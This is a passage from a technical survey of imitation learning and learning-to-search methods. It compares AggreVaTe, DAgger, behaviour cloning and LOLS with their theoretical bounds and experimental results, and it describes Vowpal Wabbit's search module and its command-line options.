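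AggreVaTe needs more runs than DAgger, because a run of 1,000 decisions gives DAgger 1,000 labelled states but gives AggreVaTe only the cost of one action in one state. AggreVaTe's guarantee also weakens when it tries actions at random and learns to predict their costs by regression. This can add up to 2T√(|A|·r) to the total cost, where T is the number of decisions, |A| is the number of actions and r is the squared-error regret of the best regressor. For ten words and 40 tags, r = 0.0001 still allows about 1.3 extra wrong tags. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. They also note that the need for more runs matters less in structured prediction, where one can often compute the reference policy's cost-to-go directly.

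The paper has no experiments, but it provides a guarantee for SEARN's shortcut of using reference roll-outs, which had been a heuristic. SEARN with these roll-outs is a special case of AggreVaTe with a particular online learner.

AggreVaTe can still fail when the reference policy is much better than anything the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. An expert who takes the short road safely makes it look like the better choice, so the learner takes it too and falls. LOLS, a later generalization of AggreVaTe, addresses this by using the learned policy for some of the roll-outs.

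### Does interaction beat cloning?

The argument for all these algorithms starts from the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if it minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the reference action. The sum of these losses over a sequence is the log loss of the whole sequence, which allows a different proof.

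Let ρ be the probability that the learned policy and a deterministic reference policy disagree at least once in T decisions. The extra cost is at most Tρ. It makes no difference which of the two policies is running, because they share the same path until they first disagree. The older analysis bounded the error rate per decision and multiplied it by T to get a bound on ρ. With log loss, one can bound ρ directly, and this saves a factor of T. If |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and n is the number of training sequences, the bounds on the extra cost grow as follows:

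| Method | Extra cost, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Cloning that counts errors | T² log\|Π\| / n |
| Cloning with log loss | T log\|Π\| / n |
| DAgger | uT log\|Π\| / n |

When u = 1, DAgger has no advantage. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which no algorithm, interactive or not, can guarantee an extra cost below the order of T/n.

The result assumes that the reference policy is one the learner can choose. Removing the factor of T also requires that log|Π| not grow with T, which usually means using one classifier for all positions. With a separate classifier for each position, as in forward training, interaction can still help.

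The 2011 experiments probably fall outside these assumptions. A linear controller is unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly, and Mario's teacher used the game's internal state, which wasn't available to the learner. If the assumptions had held, log-loss cloning should have kept improving with more data. The clones in both games stopped improving, but they used other losses, so this isn't a direct test. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, the learner had the same network architecture as its teacher, so the main assumption held. Longer runs did not noticeably widen the performance gap between learner and teacher in a walking simulation or an Atari game.

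In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied learners that cannot represent their teacher. Log-loss cloning can then do worse than the best available policy by a factor proportional to T, even with unlimited data. Interaction does not necessarily fix this, since their lower bound also covers forward training. However, they measure how closely the learner reproduces the teacher's whole sequences, so a policy that makes a mistake and recovers with little harm still scores badly.

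Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a clearer benefit. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, only needs a learner that can represent the teacher's expected future reward, which can be much simpler than the teacher's behaviour. They prove that this assumption alone is not enough for any offline method. In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. DAgger also interacts with its teacher, so interaction alone doesn't explain the result. Foster and colleagues had already built a two-step problem, which they call somewhat contrived, where AggreVaTe learns from a handful of runs and DAgger needs many.

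The comparison also depends on whether one counts whole labelled sequences, as Foster and colleagues do, or labelled states, as Li and Zhang (2024) do in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Li and Zhang's variant of DAgger asks for one label per round. In theory it beats cloning if an interactive label costs less than about R/u times an ordinary one, where R is the largest possible total reward. On several simulated robot tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Needing fewer labels saves work when a human teacher provides them, but a tagged corpus already contains the answer for every state the tagger can reach.

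Noise makes a larger difference. Sriraman and colleagues proved that when the teacher's actions are corrupted, offline learning can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with T to match the uncorrupted teacher. Interactive learning needs only polynomially many if the learner knows how the corruption works, a condition that Di, Li and colleagues point out in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Cloning also has difficulty with continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T even in apparently benign control systems. That result doesn't apply to tagging, where the choices are discrete.

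Language models are now trained in a similar way to DAgger, through on-policy distillation. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model supplies next-word probabilities at each point. Di and colleagues cite evidence that the teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the student's text gets longer. DAgger relies on good answers in whatever state the learner reaches. Under Hamming loss, a reference policy that reads off the correct tags can always provide them, but a learned teacher model may not.

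## Improving on a flawed teacher with LOLS, and the search module of Vowpal Wabbit

The guarantees for SEARN, DAgger and AggreVaTe all compare the learner with its reference policy, so they are weak if that policy is poor. Chang and colleagues give the example of a rule-based system that chooses the layout of a busy web page. The system can serve as the reference policy, but a learner that only matches it is useless because the site already has the system. Their algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), can outperform its reference policy.

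### The grid of roll-in and roll-out

Chang and colleagues classify algorithms by the policy that does the roll-in and the policy that does the roll-out. They reach a verdict on each combination:

| Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Can fail badly | Can fail badly | Can fail badly |
| Learned | AggreVaTe: can miss easy improvements if the reference is flawed | LOLS: the recommended choice | Reinforcement learning, which is much harder |

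With learned roll-in and learned roll-outs, training never consults the reference policy, so the learner has to find good outputs by trial and error.

SEARN and DAgger fit this grid only loosely. SEARN uses a mixture for both roll-in and roll-out, and it draws a new policy at every state, so a roll-out can switch between the reference policy and a classifier several times. If both have equal weight, the reference policy has about a one in a thousand chance of making all of the next ten decisions. LOLS draws one policy for each roll-out and uses it to finish the output. Its guarantee depends on the result that the average cost of a decision is a weighted average of the two policies' costs-to-go. DAgger belongs in the row for learned roll-in but has no column, because it only needs the reference policy's preferred decision.

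### Where reference roll-in fails

One of their counterexamples has two decisions. The first is between a and b. The second is between c and d after a, or between e and f after b. The reference policy picks a and then c, but it would pick f after b. The paths a–c and b–f both have a loss of 0, while b–e has a high loss, say 10.

Reference roll-in visits only the start and the state after a. At the start, b has zero cost because the reference roll-out continues with f. This ties it with a, so the classifier may learn to choose b, which leads to a state for which it has no training examples. If it chooses at random there, its average loss is 5, even though every decision it learned had zero training cost.

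Learned roll-outs would reveal the danger of b in this case. Chang and colleagues therefore add a variant in which the features at the start don't distinguish a from b, so the learner takes b half the time regardless of the costs. Training still produces no example for the state after b, because each trial allows only one departure from the reference path and taking b is that departure. Learned roll-in fixes the problem in both variants because it visits that state.

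### Where reference roll-outs fail

The other counterexample requires a flawed teacher. The first decision is again between a and b, but the second is now between c and d in both cases. The two later states have identical features, so the learner must make the same choice in both. These losses are illustrative:

| Decisions | Loss |
|---|---|
| a, then c | 1.0 |
| a, then d | 0.9 |
| b, then c | 1.1 |
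| b, then d | 0 |

The reference policy picks a and would follow either first decision with c. With reference roll-outs, choosing a leads to a loss of 1.0 and choosing b to a loss of 1.1, so the learner picks a. After a, it learns that d is better than c. Its final loss is 0.9, slightly below the reference policy's 1.0, and its classifier fits the training costs perfectly. Yet changing only the first decision to b would reduce the loss to 0. Reference roll-outs don't reveal this improvement because the reference policy never follows b with d.

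If the learned policy now does half of the roll-outs, the average cost is 0.95 for a and 0.55 for b once that policy picks d, and the learner switches to b.

### How LOLS trains

LOLS goes through the training data one sentence at a time. For each position in the sentence, it does the following:

1. The current learned policy tags all the words before that position.
2. LOLS tries every possible tag there. After each trial tag, the reference policy finishes the sentence with probability β_out, and otherwise the learned policy does.
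3. LOLS turns the resulting losses into costs in the same way as SEARN.

A sentence of T words produces T cost-sensitive examples. LOLS uses them to update an online classifier, then moves on to the next sentence. The theory applies to a policy picked at random from those of all rounds, but in practice keeping the latest one is enough. With β_out = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe.

### Two kinds of regret

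A policy is *locally optimal* if no change to a single decision improves its expected loss. Let J(π̄) be the expected loss of the final policy and J(π\*) that of the reference policy. Let Jₜ be the lowest expected loss that one can get by changing only the decision at step t, using any policy available to the learner. Theorem 3 in the LOLS paper bounds a weighted sum:

β_out · [J(π̄) − J(π\*)] + (1 − β_out) · Σₜ [J(π̄) − Jₜ] ≤ Tδ

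The first bracket is the regret to the reference policy, and the sum over t is the regret to one-step deviations. On the right, δ is the average excess cost of the learner's decisions over the best decision for each of the two roll-out policies.

If the reference policy is optimal, the first bracket can't be negative, so a small δ forces the learned policy to be close to locally optimal. If the reference policy is bad, the learned policy can improve on it a lot, which makes the bracket negative and allows a large regret to one-step deviations. For example, with β_out = 0.5 and a learned policy that beats the reference by 10, that regret can be as high as 10 + 2Tδ.

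However, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. A policy no better than a bad teacher also satisfies the bound if it is locally optimal. This can happen when improving the policy requires changing two decisions together, because changing either one alone makes the policy worse.

δ also does not always shrink to zero with more data, even if the learner can represent any policy. Suppose one decision leads to a loss of 0 when the reference policy does the roll-out and 1 when the learned policy does, while the alternative leads to losses of 1 and 0 respectively. Either decision has an average loss of 0.5, but δ compares that average with the loss of the best decision for each roll-out policy separately, which is 0 in both cases.

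Local optimality can also take very long to reach. For Theorem 4, Chang and colleagues consider policies that make T yes-or-no decisions based only on the step number, so each policy is a string of T bits and a one-step deviation flips one bit. They choose the losses so that an algorithm moving to the best neighbouring string must follow a long winding path. For T = 3, the path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Its length is of order 2ᵀ, and 2³⁰ is about a billion. The result applies to LOLS, and it holds even if the algorithm knows the exact expected loss of every neighbour. The construction doesn't work for Hamming loss, so it is less of a worry for tagging.

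For the web page problem, Chang and colleagues give a bandit version of LOLS, in which the learner sees only the loss of the output it produced. It usually uses what it has learned, but occasionally explores by trying one random decision at one random position. If there were 40 options, it multiplies the observed loss by 40 and records zero for the others, so its estimate of each option's loss is right on average. Its average regret after N examples shrinks roughly like 1/N^(1/3), apart from any regret caused by the limits of the policy class.

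### LOLS against SEARN

Chang and colleagues tested the whole grid and SEARN on three tasks. The first was dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. The parser goes through the sentence from left to right, choosing among three actions. Chang and colleagues used three reference policies: an optimal one; a suboptimal one that picks the right action when it is obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise; and a bad one that always picks arbitrarily. The suboptimal policy was realistic because it had been the default before researchers worked out how to compute an optimal one.

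The second task was part-of-speech tagging, trained on 38,000 sentences. The third was a classification task with five labels, in which the program reaches a label by repeatedly splitting the set of labels in half. LOLS used β_out = 0.5 throughout. Parsing and tagging scores are the percentage of words correct, and for classification a lower cost is better:

| Task and reference policy | SEARN | LOLS | Learned roll-in, reference roll-outs | Learned roll-in, learned roll-outs |
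|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, optimal | 84.0 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| Parsing, suboptimal | 81.1 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Parsing, bad | 63.4 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 87.5 |
| Tagging, optimal | 94.88 | 94.13 | 95.61 | 94.10 |
| Classification cost, optimal | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Classification cost, bad | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

The parsing results are the best evidence for LOLS. Replacing the optimal teacher with a bad one lowered the score of LOLS by only 1.1 points, but lowered the score with reference roll-outs by 14.9. With an optimal teacher, reference roll-outs did slightly better than the mixture LOLS uses, as the theory suggests.

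Chang and colleagues report tagging scores of 94.88% for SEARN and 94.13% for LOLS, which contradicts their statement that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN on all tasks. Reference roll-outs scored higher than both. Under Hamming loss, reference roll-outs give exact costs, while the costs from learned roll-outs include the classifier's later mistakes.

"Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher" also makes too strong a claim when it says that reference roll-in is always bad. In tagging with reference roll-outs, reference roll-in scored 95.58%, practically the same as learned roll-in. In parsing with an optimal teacher and learned roll-outs, it did better than learned roll-in, with 88.2% against 86.9%. But it failed badly in classification with a bad teacher, where its cost with reference roll-outs was 1.670, about six times that of learned roll-in.

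LOLS and SEARN differed in several ways in this comparison. LOLS learned online, while SEARN learned in batches and used a mixture for its roll-in. SEARN's mixing weight followed one fixed schedule, whereas the SEARN paper had tuned the weight in every round. The comparisons within the grid are cleaner because only the roll-in and roll-out policies differ.

### A tagger in a few lines

These experiments ran on Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source program for fast online learning. Daumé, Langford and Ross (2014), in *Efficient programmable learning to search*, describe its search module, and a later version of the paper appeared in 2016 as *A Credit Assignment Compiler for Joint Prediction*. The programmer writes only the code that produces an output, and the module turns it into a training procedure. In outline, and following the example in Vowpal Wabbit's *Learning to Search Sub System*, a tagger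 looks like this:

```
def tag_sentence(words):
    tags = []
    for word in words:
        tag = predict(word, reference=word.true_tag, history=tags)
        loss(tag != word.true_tag)
        tags.append(tag)
    return tags
```

At test time, `predict` returns the classifier's choice, and the true tag and the call to `loss` have no effect. During training, the module calls the same function many times. In the first run, the roll-in policy makes all the decisions and the module stores the features. To find the cost of tagging "saw" as a noun, the module runs the function again. `predict` then returns the stored tag for "John", noun for "saw", and the roll-out policy's choice for "Mary", while `loss` adds up the mistakes. With three possible tags, "John saw Mary" takes one initial run and nine more to try each tag for each word.

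The programmer never has to define a state. Daumé and colleagues prove that any program that always ends, makes discrete choices through `predict` and reports a loss is equivalent to a search space, in which a state is the list of choices so far. The loss can therefore be quite unusual. One of their example programs reports the highest label anywhere in a sequence, and its loss penalizes missing a high label more heavily than a false alarm.

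### Making the reruns cheap

For T words and k tags, the reruns need on the order of kT² predictions, but many of these are repeats. If a prediction depends only on the current word and the previous tag, at most kT of them are distinct. The module computes each distinct prediction once and stores it for reuse.

The search module also jumps straight to the word where the trial tag goes, and it can stop early when that tag no longer makes a difference. Suppose a wrong tag on "saw" changes the next word's tag but not the one after that. From there on, the run is the same as an earlier one, so the module adds the stored loss for the rest of the sentence. Stopping early only works if the loss splits into a part before that point and a part after it, as Hamming loss does.

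Daumé and colleagues measured the savings on the task of finding names in text. Storing predictions for reuse reduced the number computed from 18.6 million to 1.7 million and the training time from 2.23 to 1.76 minutes. Skipping parts of runs reduced the time further, to 1.24 minutes. These shortcuts are provably correct for SEARN, whose policy stays fixed while it generates examples. In DAgger-like training, the policy changes after each update, so stored predictions can be out of date. The test used DAgger-like training, but accuracy hardly changed.

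### Speed and accuracy

On part-of-speech tagging with 912,000 training words, the search module reached high accuracy within a few minutes. A classifier that tagged every word independently trained in under a minute but levelled off at 95% accuracy. CRF++, a popular CRF program, took over five hours to match that classifier, although running it on eight threads would have made it about four times faster. Another CRF program, which uses stochastic gradient descent, took about twice as long as the search module.

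Part of the module's advantage in tagging came from its features. When Daumé and colleagues gave those features to the faster CRF program, its accuracy rose to 96.5%, matching the module's, and its speed stayed essentially the same. When the task was finding names, the same features made the CRF worse, and the module beat every competitor even with the features chosen for CRF++. They write that this was the first time they had seen learning to search clearly outperform other structured methods on identical features.

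The trained module was also fast, processing about 218,000 words per second when finding names, compared with nearly 100,000 for CRF++. The module's tagger took six lines of task-specific code, compared with between 777 and 1,068 for the rival programs.

The 2016 version adds dependency parsing, with more modest results. On English newspaper text, the module attached 91.9% of words correctly, while the best published parser reached 94.4%. Using only words and part-of-speech tags as features, it beat the Dyna parser on two of ten other treebanks, tied on two and lost on six.

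### Choosing the algorithm

The code for version 8.8.1, in Vowpal Wabbit's *search.cc*, has separate options for roll-in, roll-out and the way of combining rounds. These settings come closest to the published algorithms:

| Algorithm | Options |
|---|---|
| SEARN | `--search_interpolation policy` |
| DAgger | `--search_rollin learn --search_rollout none` |
| AggreVaTe | `--search_rollin learn --search_rollout ref` |
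| LOLS | `--search_rollin learn --search_rollout mix_per_roll` |

Every row except SEARN's uses the default, `--search_interpolation data`, which keeps updating a single policy. A comment in the code describes this as running "as dagger".

The module doesn't fully match LOLS. Chang and colleagues used version 7.8 and set β_out with `--search_beta`. In version 8.8.1, that option works only when mixing policies. The default mode calculates the learned policy's share of the mixture as 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, where n is the number of training examples so far and a is the value of `--search_alpha`. By default a is 10⁻¹⁰, so after a million examples the learned policy's share is only 0.01%. With this default, the reference policy does nearly all the roll-outs, so the LOLS row amounts to AggreVaTe.

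The same formula matters under the default settings, where both roll-in and roll-out use the mixture, so training stays very close to training on correct histories. Daumé and colleagues keep the reference policy in the mixture on purpose, because they found that online DAgger needs it for many updates to perform well. In their experiments they tried values of a from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶, which give the learned policy a 0.01% to 60% share of the mixture after one pass over the tagging data. The module's good tagging scores are therefore not clear evidence for training on the learner's own states, particularly since roll-in made almost no difference to tagging in the LOLS experiments.

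Debian's *VW(1)*, the December 2020 manual page for version 8.6.1, gives the options the same names and defaults. Vowpal Wabbit's website still lists learning to search as a feature. Development looks slow, though. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, counts four pushes and three pull requests over an unspecified period.

### Neural descendants

Later work replaced the linear classifier with neural networks. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) trains a network by gradient steps on AggreVaTe's costs. SEARNN (2018) uses roll-ins and roll-outs to train recurrent networks, which produce text one word or character at a time. With a large vocabulary, trying every word at every position takes too much computation, so SEARNN tries only a sample.

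On-policy distillation of language models needs no roll-outs, because the teacher model scores every possible next word at once. This takes much less computation, but like DAgger it trains the student to match the teacher at each step, regardless of the quality of the finished text.
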